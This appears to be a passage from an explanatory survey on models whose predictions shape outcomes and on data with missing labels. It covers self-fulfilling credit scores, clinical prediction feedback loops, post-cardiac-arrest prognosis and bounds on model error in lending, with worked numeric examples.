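In general, ε is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The other two quantities describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. γ is its minimum curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best model, and β is how much its slope can change when the data change. When the loss curves sharply, a small change in the data moves the best model only a little. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, γ and β are both 2 for the changes that occur, so the factor is 0.2, and the distance shrinks from 12.5 to 2.5, 0.5 and 0.1.

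If outcomes respond too strongly to predictions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app predicts the chance of a jam on a road, and drivers avoid the road whenever the prediction is 50% or more. If the app predicts 0%, everyone takes the road and it jams. The retrained app predicts 100%, everyone stays away, and the next version predicts 0% again. A prediction of 50% has the smallest squared error, even though the road is then always clear.

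A stable model need not be optimal either. In the lending example, the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 16.7. The lender then predicts a 66.7% default rate for the first group, whose actual rate is 63.3%. The prediction is more than three points too high, yet the average squared error is 0.2333, slightly lower than the stable model's 0.2344. The exaggerated predictions push one group closer to certain default and the other closer to certain repayment, which makes both easier to predict. They also cause extra defaults in the first group.

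Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models are close together when the response is weak and the loss is well behaved. In other cases they can be far apart, so Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, developed methods that search directly for the optimal model. The convergence result also assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows that retraining only on accepted cases can lead to a model arbitrarily far from the stable one.

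### Credit scores that cause defaults

It is hard to tell whether real credit scores cause defaults, because people with low scores usually have other financial problems. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) found a rule that changes the score without changing anything in the credit report.

When someone applies for credit, the lender's request to see their report, called an inquiry, can lower their score. Several inquiries within 14 days count as one, so two people with otherwise identical reports can have different scores if one applied to two lenders 13 days apart and the other 16 days apart. Duarte and Fonseca compared people on either side of the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. One more counted inquiry lowered the score by five points on average.

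The lower score had no effect on default among people with clean records, but it raised the default rate by 3.2 percentage points over two years among those with earlier derogatory marks, such as missed payments. Perhaps a difference of five points rarely changes the offers someone with a clean record gets, but is enough to push a person with a poor record below a lender's cutoff.

For the second group, Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. If low scorers in that group defaulted 10 percentage points more often than high scorers, the scores themselves would cause at least 1.3 of those points.

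The design is persuasive because few people have reason to time their applications around the fourteenth day. But the results only describe people who apply for credit more than once in a short period, and 3.2 points is a surprisingly large response to a five-point change on a scale that usually runs from 300 to 850.

Duarte and Fonseca also show that a scoring company's incentive to prevent such defaults depends on how its scores are judged. Suppose a company labels 1,000 people high-risk and 1,000 low-risk, and the high-risk label causes 100 extra defaults.

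| | Label has no effect | Label causes 100 defaults |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk group defaults | 20% | 30% |
| Low-risk group defaults | 10% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Average squared error of correct forecasts | 0.125 | 0.150 |

The AUC rises because the extra defaulters were all people the company had rated as risky, and AUC counts a default the company caused the same as one it foresaw. A company judged on the accuracy of its forecasts would want to avoid the extra defaults, because the expected error is larger for a 30% risk than for a 20% risk, even when the forecast probability is exactly right. (In the example with two groups, causing defaults raised the lender's accuracy only because the risky group's default rate was already above 50%.) Lenders and researchers commonly judge credit models by AUC, even though it can rise when a lender causes defaults.

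### Predictions that doctors act on

In medicine, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes, the purpose of predicting a condition is often to prevent it, so a useful prediction may turn out wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 60% risk, the doctors treat them all immediately, and only 30 develop low blood pressure. The model appears to overestimate the risk twofold. If the hospital retrains it on these results, it will predict 30% for the next such patients. Doctors who treat only patients above 50% will then leave them untreated, and 60 in 100 will develop the condition.

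The opposite happens when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and they die. When the hospital retrains the model, the predicted chance falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't tell from its own patients.

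A model can do this kind of harm while appearing to work better. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to every patient with late-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only patients with good prospects, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With 100 patients of each type, the results might be:

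| | Everyone treated | Only good prospects treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model's AUC rises because the patients it rated as poor prospects now do even worse.

A fall in AUC isn't reliable evidence of harm either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting with two kinds of patient, where doctors had previously treated everyone or no one.

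| Before the model | With the model, doctors treat | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Patients with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Patients with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model in this setting is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it hasn't changed patients' outcomes. If 40% of a group survived before and 40% survive afterwards, the new decisions haven't changed that group's survival. Hospitals therefore can't expect a model that improves survival to stay calibrated.

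Balcarcel and colleagues recommend judging a model by what happens to patients. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign hospitals or wards to use the model or not, then compare their patients' outcomes. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Another option is to predict the outcome under each possible treatment, as Coston and colleagues do for the hotline. A doctor would then see that radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% for a fast-growing tumour and does nothing for a slow-growing one. Models that make such predictions are best trained on data from randomised trials, because doctors may otherwise choose treatments using information missing from the data.

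### When ending treatment removes the outcome

When doctors withdraw life support from a patient left comatose by a cardiac arrest, the patient's file records a death. That death doesn't show whether the patient would have woken up with continued treatment, even though it looks like an ordinary label.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, examined 2,391 patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest at one American hospital. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and survived to leave hospital, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers counted even the deaths from organ failure or another arrest as uncertain, because doctors might have held back some treatments. The recovery rate was therefore between 26%, if none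 of the 1,431 could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have.

Most research assumes that no patient who died after doctors withdrew treatment could have survived. A model trained on that assumption partly learns to predict when doctors withdraw treatment. Doctors can be misled in the same way, because each death after withdrawal seems to confirm that the prognosis was poor.

Elmer and colleagues asked 38 international experts to estimate each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. Three or four experts reviewed each case together, including the brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and then answered separately on a seven-point scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not". The experts spent 1,032 hours on this.

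| Experts' estimates of the chance of recovery | Patients |
|---|---|
| All below 1% | 518 (36%) |
| Some below 1%, some 1% or more | 686 (48%) |
| All 1% or more | 227 (16%) |

The researchers chose 1% because earlier work had found that doctors consider it an important threshold. They tested the experts by including 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing this. The typical answer for these patients was the top category, and no answer was below the 25–50% category. This shows that the experts could recognise patients who were going to recover, but not whether their low estimates for the others were right. The experts also knew that the 1,431 had died, and those who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than the other experts.

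*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* uses these estimates to train a model on 2,497 patients from the same hospital, of whom 1,429 had uncertain outcomes. Training minimises the error on patients with known outcomes plus a penalty for departing from the experts' average estimate on the rest. The researchers varied the penalty's strength and also gave extra weight to known poor outcomes.

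| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, uncertain outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate penalty, poor outcomes count 8 times | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong penalty, poor outcomes count 32 times | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

An ordinary AUC test would rate the three models as equal, because lowering everyone's predicted chance of recovery barely changes the ranking. But the first model predicts a good chance of recovery for many of the uncertain patients, while the third predicts a poor one for almost everyone.

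The first model probably overestimates the chance of recovery. It was trained on 1,068 patients, 726 (68%) of whom recovered. If the experts are right and, say, 3% of the uncertain patients would have recovered, the rate among all 2,497 is about 31%. The model uses only a few early measurements, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain, so it can't fully distinguish patients whose treatment continued from those whose treatment stopped. The right prediction for a given set of measurements is therefore an average over both groups, which will look too low for patients with known outcomes. A better model should therefore have somewhat higher error on known outcomes.

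The other two models seem to overcorrect, however. Predicting a 68% chance for every patient with a known outcome would produce a squared error of 0.218, lower than either of theirs. Even the third model's five-point gap is large if doctors are deciding whether a patient's chance is above or below 1%.

The experts' estimates can't be checked against what would have happened if life support had continued. Some researchers have looked to countries where law or custom prevents doctors from withdrawing it. These countries are medicine's closest equivalent to a lender that accepts every applicant. Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors there may still treat patients less intensively when they expect a poor outcome.

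## From 2022: bounds on what the missing labels could show

In the cardiac arrest study, the share of patients who could have recovered was between 26% and 86%, depending on how many of those with uncertain outcomes could have done so. In 1989 the economist Charles Manski used such ranges as a starting point for analysing selected data. An analyst first calculates the range from the records without making assumptions, then checks how much each added assumption narrows it. Since 2022, several research groups have used this approach to evaluate predictive models on data with selective labels.

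### The range without assumptions

The loan officer accepted 500 of 1,000 applicants with identical files, and 80 of the 500 defaulted. If all 500 rejected applicants would have repaid, the default rate among the 1,000 is 80/1,000, or 8%. If all of them would have defaulted, it is 580/1,000, or 58%. The records would look the same at every rate in between. The range is as wide as the share of applicants rejected, so processing more applications at the same rejection rate doesn't narrow it.

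Data from a more lenient officer narrow the range. The second officer accepted 750 of another 1,000 such applicants, and 165 of them defaulted. The other 250 outcomes are missing, so the default rate lies between 16.5% (165/1,000) and 41.5% (415/1,000). Applicants were assigned to officers at random, so apart from sampling error the true rate must lie in both officers' ranges, and the narrower one applies.

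Unlike the straight line through the two officers' records, this calculation doesn't require them to rank applicants in the same order, and differences in their preferences can even narrow the range. The officer who preferred applicants who made a poor impression made 750 loans and had 210 defaults, which gives a range of 21% to 46%. Combining this with the lenient officer's range leaves 21% to 41.5%. The bounds also rule out the 52% that Chen and colleagues' formula gave for the officer who preferred poor impressions, although that estimate had looked plausible on its own.

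### Limiting how far the rejected can differ

Lenders usually know something about the people they reject. *Hidden Tails* expresses that knowledge as a limit on the odds of default, meaning the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Among people with the same recorded features, the odds for rejected applicants must lie between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for accepted ones, for a value of Γ that the analyst chooses.

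The officer's borrowers had odds of default of 80 to 420, or 0.190. If Γ is 3, the odds for the rejected applicants lie between 0.063 and 0.571. Odds of o correspond to a rate of o/(1 + o), so between 6.0% and 36.4% of the 500 rejected applicants would default, which is 30 to 182 people. Adding the 80 recorded defaults gives 110 to 262 defaults among the 1,000 applicants.

| Limit on the odds (Γ) | Default rate among the rejected | Default rate among all applicants |
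|---|---|---|
| 1 (missing at random) | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.7% to 27.6% | 12.3% to 21.8% |
| 3 | 6.0% to 36.4% | 11.0% to 26.2% |
| 5 | 3.7% to 48.8% | 9.8% to 32.4% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 8% to 58% |
| Truth | 34% | 25% |

The true odds for the rejected were 2.7 times those for the accepted, so the range for a limit of 2 misses the true value. The same limit gives 19.6% to 25.5% from the second officer's records. The two ranges overlap only between 19.6% and 21.8%, so combining them would give the lender a narrower range that is still wrong.

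The odds ratio is the same whether we compare repayment between accepted and rejected applicants or acceptance between future repayers and future defaulters. The officer accepted 56% of future repayers and 32% of future defaulters, so the odds of acceptance were also 2.7 times as high for repayers. Bücker's estimates for the German bank therefore apply here too. The 95% set for that bank's ratio ran from 1.6 to about 630,000, so its records don't establish whether a limit of 3 holds.

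Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, put such limits into one framework. They define δ(X) as the default rate among the rejected minus the rate among the accepted, for people with the same features. Then

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | X) × δ(X)

For the officer's applicants this is 16% + 0.5 × 18 points = 25%. The analyst sets a lowest and a highest possible δ. Setting both to zero assumes that labels are missing at random, and setting them as far apart as possible gives the range that holds without assumptions.

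The simplest choice in between multiplies the accepted applicants' default rate by a range of factors. If rejected applicants are one to two times as likely to default as accepted ones, the officer's applicants have a default rate of 16% to 24%. This method replaces parcelling's single multiplier with a range, so the lender no longer has to guess 2.125 exactly, but the range has to contain it.

Other methods assume a limit on how strongly hidden information affected past decisions, as the Robust Deconfounder does for ratings. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to assume a limit on the outcomes, because it is hard to reason about what influenced a judge or a doctor. Lending adds a second decision to reason about, because the applicant can accept or decline the bank's offer. A limit on decisions also implies a limit on outcomes, so their method can use either.

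### Where the limit can come from

An analyst can try several limits, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in the bail study when they varied their assumption about how often jailed defendants would have missed court. Rambachan and colleagues also show how to derive the limits from data.

One source is a related outcome that the lender can see for everyone, such as default on a credit card. Suppose that 30% of the officer's rejected applicants defaulted on a card, and that card and loan outcomes differed for 8% of borrowers. If the same is true of the rejected applicants, between 22% and 38% of them would default on the loan. The default rate for all 1,000 applicants is then between 19% and 27%. But the 8% comes from borrowers, and the lender can't check that it also holds for the rejected applicants.

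Bounds can also come from comparing several officers. Each officer's records give a range for every kind of file, and the lender keeps the highest of the lower ends and the lowest of the upper ends.

Shadow variables can give ranges too. The earlier example gave an exact answer of 250 defaults because the officer treated renters and owners alike. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) allows a variable to break that condition by a stated amount, and the range widens as the amount grows. Suppose a renter's chance of acceptance could be up to 10% higher or lower than that of an owner with the same outcome, for instance 35% instead of 32%. The estimate could then be anything from 191 to 301 defaults, so even a small departure makes it much less precise.

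### How wrong a credit score could be

A range for the missing outcomes also gives a range for a model's error. Suppose a model predicts a 16% risk of default for each of the officer's applicants. Its squared error is 0.026 for each repayer and 0.706 for each defaulter. The average squared error is 0.134 if 16% of applicants default and 0.189 if 24% do.

Some measures need more care because the missing outcomes affect both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants with steady jobs and 1,000 without, and its model flags everyone without a steady job. If the labels are missing at random, 50 applicants with steady jobs and 250 without would default, so the model flags 250 of 300 future defaulters, or 83%. If rejected applicants in each group are instead between one and two times as likely to default as accepted ones, the steady group could contain 50 to 55 defaulters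 and the other group 250 to 425. The share flagged is lowest, at 250/305 or 82%, when the steady group has 55 defaulters and the other group has 250. It is highest, at 425/475 or 89%, when the steady group has 50 and the other group has 425.

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications that Commonwealth Bank of Australia received between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers trained a credit score on the funded loans. They assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same features, and at most a chosen number of times as likely.

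| Measure | Unfunded like funded | Highest factor allowed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.143 | 2 | 0.138 to 0.182 |
| AUC | 0.637 | 1.5 | 0.575 to 0.705 |
| AUC, income above the median | 0.603 | 1.25 | 0.567 to 0.653 |
| AUC, income below the median | 0.616 | 1.25 | 0.581 to 0.654 |

If unfunded applicants were like funded ones, the score's squared error would be 0.169 for applicants with incomes below the median and 0.136 for those above it. The ranges for the two groups start to overlap at a factor of 1.69, so anyone who argues that the score is equally accurate for both has to argue that unfunded applicants may be at least 1.69 times as likely to default. That is plausible, since the loan officer's factor was 2.125. Measured by AUC, the score's accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups even before the researchers allowed for private information.

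There are two reasons to be cautious about this application. Predicting "no default" for everyone would give a squared error of about 0.02 on the funded loans, far below 0.143, so the score's outputs can't be realistic default probabilities for ordinary borrowers. The assumption that unfunded applicants are never safer is also doubtful. Some of them turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because a competitor offered a better rate, and may be unusually good risks.

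The researchers also built a cautious score that gives each applicant the highest default risk the limit allows. With a factor of 2, using this score to fund the safest third would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications. The ranking changes because the limit allows a higher risk for groups the bank rarely funded. For example, suppose 4% of borrowers default in each of two groups, and the bank funded 90% of applicants in the first group and 10% in the second. The highest possible default rates among all applicants are then 4% × 1.1 = 4.4% and 4% × 1.9 = 7.6%. The score therefore penalises the kinds of people the bank used to turn away, a harm Lee and colleagues warn about when a model's uncertainty comes from past exclusion.

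### Finding a better rule without the missing labels

Some comparisons have the same result whatever the missing labels are. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, first posted in June 2026, looks for such comparisons among rules that trade accuracy against fairness. It scores each rule on its error rate in each of two groups and on the gap between the groups' approval rates. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule improves one of these three numbers without worsening another.

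The missing labels affect the error rates of the current rule and all its rivals, so a fair comparison has to fill in the same labels for every rule. The paper shows that the only way of filling them in that matters is to assume the current rule is right about every case with a missing label, which makes that rule as hard to beat as possible.

Suppose a lender's current rule approves a certain kind of applicant, and 1,000 people of this kind have applied from each of two groups of equal size. In each group, the lender funded 800 of them, and 600 of those defaulted. Staff overrode the rule and denied loans to the other 200.

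| Errors per 1,000 such applicants | Rule approves them | Rule rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| If all 200 would have repaid | 600 | 200 + 200 = 400 |
| If all 200 would have defaulted | 600 + 200 = 800 | 200 |

Even in the first row, which is the most favourable to the current rule, rejecting makes 200 fewer errors. The change affects both groups equally, so the gap in approval rates stays the same. The lender can therefore tell, without knowing the 200 missing outcomes, that it should change its rule.

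The paper considers rules that give a definite yes or no to each kind of applicant. It proves that either some way of filling in the missing labels puts the rule on the frontier, or a single alternative makes fewer errors in both groups under every way of filling them in, with no wider gap in approval rates. The calculation also gives the largest improvement a lender can guarantee for both groups.

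This could matter in US law, where an employer's selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. An employer could object that nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed. That objection fails if the test finds an alternative, but finding none shows only that the records aren't enough to rule out the employer's procedure.

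The result covers yes-or-no outcomes, counts a wrong approval and a wrong rejection as equally bad, and measures fairness by approval rates, which don't depend on the missing outcomes. It also requires every kind of applicant to have some recorded repayments and some recorded defaults, so it can't assess a lender with a fixed cutoff. The paper is theoretical and doesn't apply the test to real decisions.

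### Claims about a model's worst errors

A model's average error can be low even when a few of its predictions are very bad. *Hidden Tails*, from November 2026, studies the average error among the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, a measure that financial analysts call conditional value-at-risk.

Missing labels can reverse a comparison of this kind. Suppose a lender has outcomes for a quarter of its applicants, and half of those outcomes are defaults. A model that predicts everyone will repay and a model that predicts everyone will default are equally accurate on these records. If all the missing outcomes are repayments, the first model is wrong about 12.5% of all applicants, which is a quarter of the half it predicts worst. The second is wrong about 87.5%, which includes all of the half it predicts worst. If all the missing outcomes are defaults, the figures swap.

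A limit on the odds narrows the range. With a limit of 3, between 11.0% and 26.2% of the officer's applicants would default. For the model that predicts 16% for everyone, the average squared error on the worst fifth of cases is then between 0.40 and 0.71. At the lower end, that fifth contains all the defaulters and some repayers, while at the upper end it contains only defaulters.

*Hidden Tails* then gives two rules for turning ranges into claims. A lender can state that a model's worst-case error is below some limit if the upper end of its range, plus a margin for sampling error, is below that limit. It can state that one model is better than another if the first model's whole range lies below the second's. If the ranges overlap, the comparison is undecided. The second rule is stricter than necessary, because the two ranges may rely on different ways of filling in the labels. If two models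 make the same predictions for all rejected applicants, their ranges could overlap widely even though the difference between the models is known exactly.

The paper tests the rules on Lending Club loans with known outcomes, hiding about 55% of the labels in 20 different ways, with a true odds factor of 3. Comparing three models in pairs each time gave 60 comparisons for the worst 5% of cases. With the limit set at 3, the method settled 37 of them, all correctly, and left 23 open. Under the assumption that hidden cases were like the visible ones, every comparison was settled, but 16 of 120 results were wrong, counting these 60 and another 60 for the worst 10%.

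Even with the correct limit, the ranges for each model contained the true figure in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials before the paper widened them for sampling error. After widening, they contained it in 19 or 20. With every limit below 2 that the paper tried, the ranges missed the true figure in all the trials before widening.

Among Lending Club's 2012 borrowers, a logistic regression that counted defaults double had the lowest error in the worst 5% of cases of the three models compared. But it had the highest estimated error across all 2012 applicants, assuming no private information: 0.813, compared with 0.805 for an ordinary logistic regression and 0.733 for a model built from many decision trees. About 46% of the applicants had credit scores below 660, and none of them got a loan, so these estimates depend heavily on extrapolation.

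### Retraining for the worst case

A lender that retrains on its own decisions faces missing labels in every round. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (October 2026) begins with an example in which retraining on accepted cases gives the worst possible result, even though the model doesn't affect the outcomes.

Suppose 10% of applicants live in town and 90% in the country, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 2. Its predicted odds of repayment are e^θ for town applicants and e^−θ for country applicants. At θ = 0, everyone's predicted default risk is 50%, and at θ = 2, it is 12% in town and 88% in the country. The lender accepts anyone with a predicted risk of 50% or less.

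Training on all applicants would set θ to 0, because a higher θ improves the predictions for 10% of applicants and worsens them for 90%. But if θ starts anywhere above zero, the lender accepts only people from town. They all repay, so the next round of training raises θ to 2, as far as possible from the right value, and the lender keeps refusing the other 90%. The example is artificial, since the model can't represent the fact that everyone repays, but it shows that selective labels alone can make retraining fail.

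The paper's remedy uses the rejected applicants' features, and the lender needs a lowest and a highest possible default probability for each of these applicants. Training uses the real outcomes of accepted applicants. For each rejected applicant, it calculates the model's expected error at both ends of the range and uses the larger, through a formula smooth enough for training.

In the example, even with the widest range for country applicants, 0 to 100%, training settles at θ = ln(10/9), or about 0.105, which is very close to the right value. The predicted default risks are then 47% in town and 53% in the country. But the lender still makes the same bad decision to refuse every country applicant, because 53% is above the cutoff.

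The paper proves a limit on how far this retraining can stray from the stable model, the one that full labels would lead to. In a single round, the distance from where full labels would have led is at most

(R/γ) × the average width of the range

where accepted applicants count as having a width of zero, R is the largest size of an applicant's features, and γ is the curvature of the loss. If ordinary retraining would multiply the distance to the stable model by a factor η each round, the worst-case version eventually stays within the one-round limit divided by 1 − η. With a limit of 0.1 and an η of 0.2, that is 0.125. The paper doesn't prove that the worst-case version settles on one model.

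The guarantee can be too loose to help. In the example, R is 1, γ is about 0.105 and the average width is 0.9, so the limit is 8.6, although θ can't be more than 2 from the right value. Narrower ranges lower the limit, and the paper gets them by assuming that risk changes gradually between similar people. If 8% of borrowers default at a credit score of 600, and the risk changes by at most 10 percentage points for every 100 points of score, an applicant at 550 has a risk between 3% and 13%. Unlike the odds limit, this assumption works below a fixed cutoff. But if the default rate doubles with every 100 points lost, it is 32% at a score of 400, and the assumption gives an upper end of only 28%.

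The lending experiment simulated 100,000 applicants a round for 400 rounds, using American credit score data. Scores rose or fell depending on the applicants' chances of repaying and the model's predictions. The rejected applicants' ranges started 100 points wide and shrank to about 8 points as the model learned from everyone it had accepted. The method ended closer to the stable model than any alternative did and had about the same error as a model with access to all the outcomes. Adding older accepted cases to the training data made little difference, and a doubly robust estimator failed completely, as expected when there is no overlap.

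In these runs, the researchers gave the method the true speed at which risk changes. That speed can't be estimated from accepted cases alone, so in a further test they estimated it from 2,000 applicants accepted at random. The estimate was almost twice the true value. The distance to the stable model rose from 0.212 to 0.363, but the error rose by only 0.001. A lender that had made 2,000 random loans could also train on them directly, so this test doesn't show how well the method would work for a lender that can't make random loans.

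### Making a decision from a range

One objection is that a range may not settle the decision. A lender that earns $1 on a repaid loan and loses $4 on a default breaks even at a default rate of 20%. For the officer's applicants, 20% lies inside the range without assumptions, the range from the second officer, and the range with an odds limit of 3, so the lender still doesn't know whether to lend.

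This criticism is fair for close decisions, but not all decisions are close. If a default cost $9, the break-even rate would be 10%, and the lower end of the second officer's range, 16.5%, would be enough to refuse. If a default cost $1, the break-even rate would be 50%, and the upper end, 41.5%, would be enough to approve. In the middle case, the single figure of 16% seems to settle the decision only because it relies on an assumption that the lender never stated.

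For the overall default rate to be 20% or less, at most 24% of the rejected applicants can default, so their odds of default can be at most 1.66 times the borrowers' odds. A manager who wants to approve everyone has to defend that limit. Deriving the limit this way is more useful than choosing it in advance, because a manager who preferred to lend could pick 1.5 and get a range entirely below 20%.

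If the range still includes the break-even rate, the lender needs a rule for choosing. Rambachan and colleagues choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. With the odds limit of 3, lending could lose 31 cents per applicant, at a default rate of 26.2%, while refusing loses nothing, so the lender refuses. But the answer depends on whose losses count. If a regulator values the harm of refusing a good applicant at $1, refusing could cost 89 cents per applicant, at a default rate of 11.0%, and lending is the better choice under the same rule.

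Another common rule, minimax regret, compares each choice with what would have been best and picks the one with the smaller maximum regret. If the default rate is 26.2%, lending loses 31 cents per applicant that refusing would have saved. If the rate is 11.0%, refusing gives up a profit of 45 cents. The rule therefore approves these applicants, whom the worst-case rule refuses. At the true rate of 25%, lending loses 25 cents per applicant, so refusing would have been better. If the true rate had been 12%, refusing would have given up a profit of 40 cents per applicant.

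The lender can also pay to narrow the range before it decides. *Hidden Tails* works out which missing outcomes are most valuable to reveal. An outcome is valuable if the range of its possible probabilities is wide and the model's error depends heavily on the outcome. In the tests on hidden Lending Club labels, revealing the most valuable 16% removed 61% of the uncertainty about a fixed model's worst errors, while revealing a random 16% removed 16% of it.

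The cases worth revealing may not be the ones that uncertainty-based exploration would choose. If a model predicts a 50% risk, its squared error is 0.25 whether the person defaults or repays, so the outcome doesn't help measure the model's error. For the same reason, a model that predicts 50% for everyone has a range of zero width, and its error in the worst 5% of cases is lower than the trained models' error. But it is useless for deciding who gets a loan, so a narrow range doesn't show that a model is good.

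This way of choosing applies to outcomes that already exist somewhere. A hospital can look up whether a patient had a heart attack after leaving for another hospital. A lender that wants to narrow its range has to pay for test loans instead.
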